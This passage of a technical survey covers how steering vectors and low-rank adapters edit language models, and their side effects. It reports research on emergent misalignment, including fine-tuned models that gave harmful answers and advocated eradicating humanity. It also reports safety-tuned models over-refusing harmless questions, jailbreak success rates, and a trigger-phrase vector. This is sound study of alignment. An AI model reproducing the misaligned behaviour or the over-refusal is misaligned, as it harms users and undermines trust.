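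The researchers also trained vectors from zero, using the reward directly. On SD3.5-M, these achieved 104.6% of ordinary reinforcement learning's gain on drawing words and 103.6% of its gain on human preference. In a test, 25 raters liked the resulting images about as much as those from the fully tuned models.

The vectors also reproduced unwanted changes. Tuning for human preference had cut a measure of color variation to 55% of its original value, and the fitted vectors cut it to 54%.

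### How a constant can affect each prompt differently

A fixed vector is the same for every prompt, so anything specific to the prompt has to come from the frozen model. In SD3.5-M, it comes mainly from attention, where image tokens attend to both image and text tokens.

Let m be the share of attention that one image token gives to the text. Suppose the offset moves every text key by the same vector δ and every text value by the same vector ε, and leaves the rest unchanged. The new share m′ satisfies

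m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image token's query and d is its length. The output of the attention head changes by

(m′ − m)(t − i) + m′ε

where t and i are the average values that the token reads from the text and from the image.

Two image tokens might each give 20% of their attention to the text, so that the ratio of text attention to other attention is 0.25. If the exponential factor is 4 for the first token, its ratio rises to 1 and its text share to 50%. If the factor is 1 for the second token, its share stays at 20%. In effect, the constant increases the text's influence on the first token, but what that influence is depends on the prompt.

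An experiment supports this account. The researchers ran the steered model normally, except that image tokens read the text keys and values of the unsteered model. The steered model kept only 20.5% of its gain in drawing words and 10.5% of its gain in human preference. The models tuned by reinforcement learning also lost most of their gains under the same replacement, so steering and reinforcement learning appear to work through the same mechanism.

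The shift in the text keys matters here because the other keys don't shift. If a token attends only to tokens whose keys have all shifted equally, the shift cancels, as it does for BERT's key bias. Adding an offset at every token of a language model is close to that case, apart from the effects of normalization and position. But the offset also shifts the queries, which raises some attention scores more than others. Wang and colleagues proposed this mechanism for the vector that made a model respond to a trigger phrase.

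### Whether training a constant only amplifies existing abilities

Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that the base models could already reason and that reinforcement learning only strengthened the ability. Ben-Zaken and colleagues suggested something similar about fine-tuning in 2021. Sinii and colleagues' argument assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. They call this a working assumption, and their scores do not test it.

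The claim that adding a constant only amplifies what a network can already do is not true by definition. Consider a unit that returns x − 10 when x is above 10, and zero otherwise. If x never exceeds 10, the unit always returns zero. Adding 10 to its input makes it return x for every positive x. If we say the network always contained this function, almost anything a constant achieves would count as amplification. A useful test of the claim therefore needs separate evidence of what the unedited model can do.

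The image study selected prompts that the original model had failed with three different random seeds. With a fourth seed, the model succeeded on 14.9% of them, so it had the ability but was unreliable. On the same prompts, the fixed vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an unwanted behavior. Language models often switch to a wrong answer when the user hints at it, for example by writing "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads reversed most of these switches. Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text, before any training as assistants.

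The team then computed a direction from the average difference in layer 12 activations between a base Llama model and its fine-tuned version. When they added this direction to the base model, it chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random direction had no such effect. But without a hint, the shifted model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. A model that does not know the answer may be easier to sway, so the 87% may partly reflect this lower accuracy.

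The clearest evidence against a strict amplification view comes from teaching image models new subjects. The diffusion-transformer paper fitted vectors to separately trained LoRAs that could draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The paper rightly treats this as a shortfall, but even 68% is a lot for a person the original model had never seen. Some of the likeness may come from hair, age or face shape, which the model could already draw.

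The training method may explain more than the placement. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model already produces at least occasionally. Supervised training, which was used for the LoRAs of fictional people, supplies examples from outside the model. The amplification view therefore looks well supported for vectors trained by reinforcement learning, but doubtful as a general limit on constants.

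### Where a constant shift falls short

An offset can produce the right answers in a test without encoding the idea the developer intended. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined vectors that make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. They built each vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples, then applied it to prompts whose examples had shuffled answers.

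In one experiment they kept the task the same but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Suppose the vector raises the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 by g₀ when label 0 is correct, and by g₁ when label 1 is correct. The effect splits into two parts:

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the vector's effect that follows the meaning of the labels, and T is its pull toward one literal label, whatever that label means. A vector for "give the correct answer" would have a positive S, but S was −0.315 in Qwen2.5-7B and −0.250 in Llama-3.1-8B. T was −1.094 and 0.225, respectively. Without the vector, the models followed the assigned labels 93.3% and 70.3% of the time.

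The same mistake could affect an alignment edit. If a developer computes an offset from multiple-choice questions in which the safe answer is usually A, the vector may partly encode a preference for the letter A. Swapping the labels would reveal this before release.

Shih and colleagues also compared the size of the vectors with the change that correct examples cause naturally at the same layer. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as that change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Scaled down to the natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of restoring the correct activations at all later layers. At full size, they had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well at the same size, so the original vector's effect is weak evidence of what it represents. In Llama, vectors in other directions had little effect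 or the opposite effect. The comparison covers one task and one layer per model, and it includes only averaged vectors, so trained vectors might behave differently.

Other edits to activations can change a value that the model then uses. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a hidden bit through a sequence of moves, then flipped the bit inside the activations without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the flipped value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. The edit depended on the bit's current value, because changing 0 to 1 and changing 1 to 0 require opposite vectors. A fixed offset can push the bit toward 1 whatever its current value, but it cannot flip the bit in both directions. If the two values lie on opposite sides of zero along a unit direction d, a rank-1 update can flip them by subtracting 2d(dᵀh) from the activation h.

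## What low-rank adapters can change

A low-rank adapter's effect can vary from token to token. If the adapter has enough capacity for the training data, it learns a new task about as well as full fine-tuning does, but the two methods can differ in how much they disturb the model's other abilities.

### Training and running an adapter

LoRA freezes the weight matrix W and trains the two thin matrices B and A. With its scaling factor written out, the adapted layer uses

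W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a number the developer chooses. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. Changes to A have no effect while B is zero, and they matter more as B grows.

Dividing BA by r keeps the early steps the same size at every rank. BA is a sum of r rank-1 updates, each with the same expected first step, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Adapters of different ranks learned at nearly the same pace early in training, and the best learning rate (the size of each training step) varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

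The scaling factor is part of the edit, so an inspector has to check α as well as the two matrices. Doubling α doubles the update to the weights, but the effect on behavior can grow much faster. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran a math adapter for Llama-3.1-8B at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its trained strength. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose from 6.3 to 7.2, 13.7 and then 15,562.

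The choice of layers also matters. At first, developers often adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B's attention matrices learned less well than a rank-128 adapter on its MLP matrices, although the two had about the same number of parameters. Adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.

LoRA needs about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. For an N × N weight matrix W, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back to earlier layers and N² to work out how W should change. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr multiplications for the thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, the total is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

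An adapter merged into the model's weights does not slow the model down. An unmerged adapter adds a little computation for each token, but one server can keep many adapters with a single copy of the model and apply a different one to each request. Two requests to the same server can therefore differ in whether an alignment edit is applied.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each. The supervised training used two datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters reduced the prediction error about as fast as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. The company attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity.

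By a rough calculation, a rank-1 adapter on all of Llama 3 8B's layers could memorize about 5 million tokens of training text, which is half the length of ten thousand worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each. The adapter has 2.6 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. This underestimates what the adapter can learn, because a model can learn a skill without memorizing every example.

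Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because each attempt supplies only a reward, which carries about 1 bit of information if it just marks the answer right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried about 320,000 bits in all. A rank-1 adapter can easily hold that much, and in Llama-3.1-8B it matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH.

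Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the learning rate. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A search over a narrow range of rates could easily miss the best one for LoRA, which may be why Sinii and colleagues' rank-4 adapters fell slightly short on the same model and datasets.

LoRA also lost more performance with large batches, meaning many examples per training step, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods worked best with small batches, though, so developers can usually avoid the problem.

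### Intruder dimensions

Two models can learn a task equally well through different changes to their weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the changes using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the singular value decomposition measures how far the input extends along a direction v, multiplies that length by a singular value σ, and writes the result along a direction u. The u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the v directions, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

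Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing pieces. LoRA often introduced strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ |cos(y, uᵢ)| < ε

where the uᵢ are the original singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The original vectors may span the whole space, but y can still be unlike each of them. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

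In LLaMA2-7B models trained on math or code with adapters of rank up to 256, the top ten singular vectors of the weight matrices included intruders, which are vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrices. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on math produced no intruders, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

Xie and Alanwar derived the strength at which an intruder should appear. For a square matrix with n singular values, an update in an unrelated direction has to be stronger than θ, where

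1/θ = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a number just above the largest singular value. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has one singular value of 10 and the rest are 5. With z = 10.1, θ is about 7.6. In tests on 18 adapters, the general form of this rule was right to within a factor of two on 82% of layers.

The rule also explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B, it spread its update over about 385 directions, and the strongest new one typically reached only 0.5% of the threshold. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions, so each can be much stronger.

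### Forgetting

Intruders damage abilities the model already had. In experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues, models trained on one task with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both reached the same accuracy on that task. At high learning rates, however, LoRA produced more intruders and the models forgot more.

To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the team weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 math adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening ordinary pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse.

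The risk varies widely between models. With rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found no intruders in OLMo-2's layers, but they found them in 8% to 17% of layers in Qwen and Llama models and in 91% of layers in Mistral-7B. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text then rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71. GSM8K accuracy increased from 64.6% to 68.8%, so most of the intruders were evidently unnecessary for the task.

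Repeated merging can reverse LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in retaining what a model learned earlier. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Intruder dimensions (dominant singular vectors unlike those in the pretrained weights) accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster in the LoRA models than in the fully fine-tuned one, with the largest losses at the lowest ranks.

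A later study of similar models, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), found less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% versus 59.5%) because it had learned more to begin with. A developer who plans a series of merged alignment edits would therefore need to retest the earlier edits after each new one.

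### How far the two studies conflict

The main results of Thinking Machines and Shuttleworth and colleagues are compatible. Thinking Machines measured how well a model learns the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found equal accuracy on new tasks, but then measured what happened to the model's other abilities.

Their advice on training settings is harder to reconcile. Thinking Machines recommends a learning rate 10 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and used α = 32 at every rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that higher learning rates led to more intruders and more forgetting. They also compared α = 8 at every rank with α = 2r, where r is the rank. Both settings gave the same accuracy on the new task, but the fixed α caused more forgetting.

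The company chose its settings based on how well the model learned the new task and did not measure forgetting. An alignment edit made with the same settings might therefore pass every test of the intended behavior but weaken something else the model had learned.

### TinyLoRA

Some adapters are much smaller than an ordinary rank-1 LoRA. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, fixes the thin matrices in advance, using the r strongest pieces of W, and trains only an r × r matrix between them. With TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues reduce even that matrix to a few trained numbers:

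W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the two strongest components of W, and each P is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers. Vᵀ measures how far the input extends along the two strongest input directions. The P matrices, weighted by the coefficients c and added together, mix these two measurements, and UΣ writes the result along the two strongest output directions. Training changes only the coefficients, which several weight matrices can share. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 weight matrices in its layers, so 13 coefficients provide one for each group of up to 16 matrices.

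This design rules out most intruders. The update stays within the two output directions that W uses most, so any new singular vector is a combination of those two. Its cosine with at least one of them is 0.71 or more, well above the 0.5 threshold below which Xie and Alanwar count a vector as an intruder.

Rebuilding the edit requires the original W, the same random matrices and the same decomposition of W, as well as the coefficients. An inspector who receives only the 26 bytes of coefficients therefore cannot tell what the edit does. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) store the decomposition with each adapter so that others can reproduce the edit exactly on different hardware.

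Training 13 coefficients with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by the amount of information each method has to store. Supervised training fits the model to every token of a solution, with no signal to separate the essential steps from incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides that signal. If the model makes k attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the rewards carry at most k bits. Features unrelated to success vary between attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out.

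The argument explains why supervised training needs more parameters, but not why 13 are enough. In each of three passes through the data, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208. The change must therefore be very simple. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model can already do the mathematics and mainly learns a style, such as writing longer solutions.

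The comparison varies the source of the solutions as well as the amount of information. The supervised models learned from solutions written by people, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own attempts. Supervised training on a model's own correct solutions would help separate the two explanations.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting score. Morris and colleagues also quote an earlier evaluation in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, rather than 76%. After they trained 13 coefficients on the harder MATH problems, it scored 91.8% on GSM8K, a gain of only 3.6 points over that earlier score. Prompting or answer format may therefore account for much of the 15-point gain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same training raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full fine-tuning.

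Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve in this way, because their training data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that Llama models needed about 10 times as many parameters to reach the same performance. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning tests because Qwen's original training data included material that improves performance at mathematics.

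Tests on other model families support the caution. Kulkarni and colleagues trained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models. With four or fewer coefficients, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four coefficients and 16.9 with 256. With an ordinary LoRA of 81 million parameters, it gained 28.5.

Some of the shortfall comes from the training method. Kulkarni and colleagues also searched for good coefficients by trying values and using their scores to choose the next ones. With four coefficients, this search raised the Qwen gain from 6.9 to 10.3 points.

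### Safety training stored in an adapter

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other tasks. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether using an adapter could prevent this decline. They took three existing reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained these models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and a separate model judged their answers to 310 new harmful requests.

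Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their scores on mathematics, science and coding. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices achieved similar safety and kept the scores close to those of the original models, with small losses, for example in the 14-billion-parameter model's coding.

On the mathematics and science tests, adapting the up matrices in only the middle 16 of the largest model's 48 layers worked as well as adapting them in every layer, and it worked almost as well on coding. In Llama 3 8B, an adapter on 16 up matrices would have 294,912 numbers, a little more than twice as many as one offset per layer.

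These tests did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, then tested them on other jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, where lower is better. It also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MATH-500.

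| Model | Safety training | Attacks that succeeded (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full fine-tuning with general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
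| | Full fine-tuning with general data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | Full fine-tuning with general data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

The comparison is clearest in Llama, where LoRA and full fine-tuning both stopped nearly all the attacks, but LoRA lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.2 points and full fine-tuning lowered it by 13.2. In Qwen, LoRA let more attacks through than full fine-tuning did, so part of its advantage may come from a milder change. Mistral lost more than 3 points on MMLU even with LoRA.

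The lowest MMLU scores probably reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. Two of the fully fine-tuned models scored below 10%, though guessing among four options would give about 25%. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless questions. Mixing 12,000 general examples into the training data largely restored the MMLU scores but left the models more vulnerable to attack.

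The training method matters as well as the placement. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, 29.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen after LoRA training, compared with 15.95% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data.

Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three rounds, each covering new types of jailbreak. With LoRA, the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, and its MMLU score fell by less than 1 point. With full fine-tuning, 8.65% of attacks still succeeded, and the MMLU score fell by almost 10 points. But the LoRA models learned from refusals and the fully fine-tuned models from preference pairs, so the difference may not be due only to where the changes were stored.

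### Why an adapter may do less damage

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts the safety change in directions the model hardly uses for other work. They compared the eight strongest input directions of the update ΔW with the eight strongest of the original weights W. If the two sets are perpendicular, the update has no effect on inputs that lie within W's main directions. The largest similarities were usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

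The low figure for LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so almost any unrelated update should give a small value. Ordinary activations also extend well beyond eight directions. An intruder dimension is by definition unrelated to the original directions, yet it can still cause forgetting if it is strong enough.

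On harmless prompts, LoRA safety training changed the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. On jailbreak prompts, it changed the activations more than full fine-tuning did, so the adapter had learned to act mainly on the inputs it was meant for.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a different explanation, based on how many directions each task needs. They measure this by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Full safety fine-tuning produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, although a rank-1 adapter was enough to teach refusal. The extra directions could interfere with reasoning.

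They analyze a simplified linear model in which an adapter has rank r but the new task needs only rank q. The error it adds to the original task is at most about

C(r − q)/D

where D is the stable rank of the original task and C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. If a developer uses rank 16 for a task that needs rank 1, the bound is 13% of C when D is 118.5, but 97% when D is 15.5. The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, so it does not explain why safety and reasoning would be separate in a real model.

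The theory predicts that LoRA will protect complex abilities better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite a test on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct in which LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and following instructions. They suggest that following instructions needs fewer directions than reasoning. But the three models in the table are also instruction-following models, and LoRA preserved most of their abilities. Those models are about five times larger than Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, so size may matter more than the type of ability.

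## Whether a small update has a narrow effect

Changing fewer parameters doesn't necessarily cause fewer side effects, although small safety adapters often preserved a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning did. The number of parameters limits how complicated a change can be, but even a very simple change can affect every prompt. An edit meant for one topic needs some way to recognize that topic, which may take more parameters.

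### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues separated the intended effect of an edit from the damage it does to the text. For each prompt they took two answers that differ in a target concept. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, one answer praises the restaurant and the other criticizes it. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Then

preference log-odds = ln(P₊/P₋)

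utility log-odds = ln[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference is the log-odds of one answer against the other, and utility is the log-odds of the pair against everything else the model might write. Suppose the two answers have probabilities P₊ = 3% and P₋ = 1%. Preference is then 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If an edit changes the probabilities to 1.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.94 while utility falls to −3.89.

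These definitions assume that each answer's probability is a preference multiplied by a chance of success at the task, and that both answers have the same chance of success. A shift toward a different but equally good review lowers the utility measure, just as a shift toward gibberish does.

The team edited one layer each in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared an unrestricted update of the layer's down matrix, a LoRA on the same matrix, and an offset added to the residual stream. They multiplied each edit by a strength m and measured both log-odds as m varied. The target concepts included psychopathic traits, power-seeking, and ten topics from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models toward a named concept.

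As the edit strength m moved away from 0, preference changed almost linearly at first, then curved, and flattened out at large strengths. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell on both sides and eventually leveled off. In some cases it peaked slightly away from zero, so a weak edit could improve it.

The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of edit, even though the edits differ greatly in size. In Llama 3 8B, an unrestricted update to one down matrix would have about 14,000 times as many numbers as an offset.

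The three edits behave similarly because each changes only one layer. For a given text, the earlier layers are unchanged, so the down matrix receives the same input h at every strength m. The edit then adds mΔWh, mBAh or mv, which is m times a fixed vector for each token. Raising m therefore moves the activation along a straight line in all three cases. An adapter that covers many layers would not produce a straight line, because each edited layer would change the input to the next.

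Output quality did not depend consistently on the size of the update either. AxBench gives each output one score from 0 to 2 that combines how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. After ordinary supervised training, Gemma scored 1.45 with the weight update, 1.52 with LoRA and 1.45 with the offset. Qwen scored 1.13, 1.32 and 1.58 in the same order. The offset, the smallest edit, was clearly best only in Qwen, and each score comes from just 80 test prompts.

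### The activation-manifold explanation

Xu and colleagues explain these curves with a geometric picture. They assume that ordinary texts produce activations in or near a low-dimensional region, which they call the activation manifold. They also assume that later layers interpret an activation less reliably the farther it is from this region, and that stronger edits move activations farther away on average. A validity factor D(m) represents the loss of reliability. For positive strengths it is

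D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)⁻ᵖ

where m₊ is the strength at which the path meets the region, and L and p control how quickly validity declines. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two log-odds are then

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = γD(m) + c′

where α measures how far the edit points along the model's preference direction, and β, γ, c and c′ are constants. The utility formula contains no separate term in m because of a further assumption, that the edit is roughly perpendicular to the direction that represents utility.

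For example, let α = 1, m₊ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and β = c = 0. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, D(m) is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the preference log-odds are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 lowers both the intended effect and the utility.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most cases, although it fell to 0.70 for one LoRA on test examples. This is good evidence for the shape of the curves but much weaker evidence for the manifold, because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and other mechanisms could also flatten the curves. For example, doubling an offset that is already much larger than the original activation barely changes the input to later layers, because they rescale the stream.

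Both log-odds are also measured only on prompts chosen for the target concept, so an edit could score well on both and still change the model's behavior on unrelated prompts.

### Narrow training with broad results

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated eradicating humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define it more strictly. The misaligned behavior must increase because of fine-tuning, must appear in both prompts and answers outside the training topic, and must not simply reflect a loss of ability.

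A very small update can cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after full fine-tuning, and that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. On one MLP matrix of Llama 3 8B, such an adapter would have about 0.0002% as many parameters as the model.

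Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They trained a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, a set of rank-32 adapters. Both versions gave misaligned answers to eight harmless test questions.

The training data help explain why a small update can affect behavior on other topics. If every example is about finance, the model is never penalized for giving bad advice on other topics, so training doesn't force the variable strength of a rank-1 adapter (Ah) to be zero when the user asks about another topic.

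Broad misalignment may also be easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues, as summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), argue that a general tendency to misbehave is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training examples with less error. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested this by varying the learning schedule. No strong run kept the model better aligned on other topics while fitting the training data equally well. Cao and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues also studied narrower updates, using a penalty based on how much the model's predictions change.

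The broad behavior can depend on a small part of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained separate rank-32 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each trained model, they then replaced the outputs of five of the 576 attention heads with those of the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

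The misbehavior tends to spread more across topics than across types of task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the two separately. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in others too, but its behavior changed less when it had to critique or summarize a text. A developer who tests an edit on new topics but always asks for advice could therefore misjudge the size of its side effects.

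### How rank and model size change the effect

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B fell as the adapter's rank rose. They trained adapters of four ranks on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then sampled 800 answers to questions unrelated to code from each model. If smaller updates had narrower effects, misalignment should have risen with rank.

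| Adapter rank | Misaligned, as a share of all answers (%) | Misaligned, as a share of coherent prose answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The second measure matters because higher-rank models often answered ordinary questions with code. At rank 64, only about 96 of 800 answers (12%) were prose, compared with 80% at rank 1. The decline persists among prose answers, but the rank-64 figure of 3.1% represents only about three answers.

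Drake and Eberstadt attribute the decline to capacity. They identified a direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, which they call a misalignment persona. In their account, a low-rank adapter has little room to learn the details of insecure code, so it shifts the model along this existing direction instead, while a higher-rank adapter can learn something more specific. Their evidence is that the average change in activations pointed less along the persona direction as rank increased. The cosine between the two fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

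In the main comparison, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 0.34% of the time, compared with 3.41% for a rank-32 adapter. But changing every parameter did not guarantee a narrow effect, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good medical advice.

The medical results also complicate the explanation, because the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% when the researchers steered the model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Blocking a known bad direction during training can evidently produce a more misaligned model.

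Model size mattered as well. When trained on insecure code, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Smaller models did become misaligned in two studies that trained on openly bad advice, where the harm is easier to recognize than in flawed code. Rao and colleagues caused the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter, and Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of a larger set of prompts.

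Another experiment found the opposite relationship with rank. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions about images, the model's average misalignment score (0 to 100) rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. The scores measure the severity of the worst of three answers, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

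The two studies also scaled their adapters differently. Gulati and Raval set α equal to the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 1. Drake and Eberstadt used α/√r. Under that rule, an α of 64 multiplies BA by 64 at rank 1 and by 8 at rank 64, so changing the rank can also change the strength of the update. Neither trend is reliable enough for a developer to choose a rank and assume that the effect will be narrow.

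### Offsets that cause misalignment

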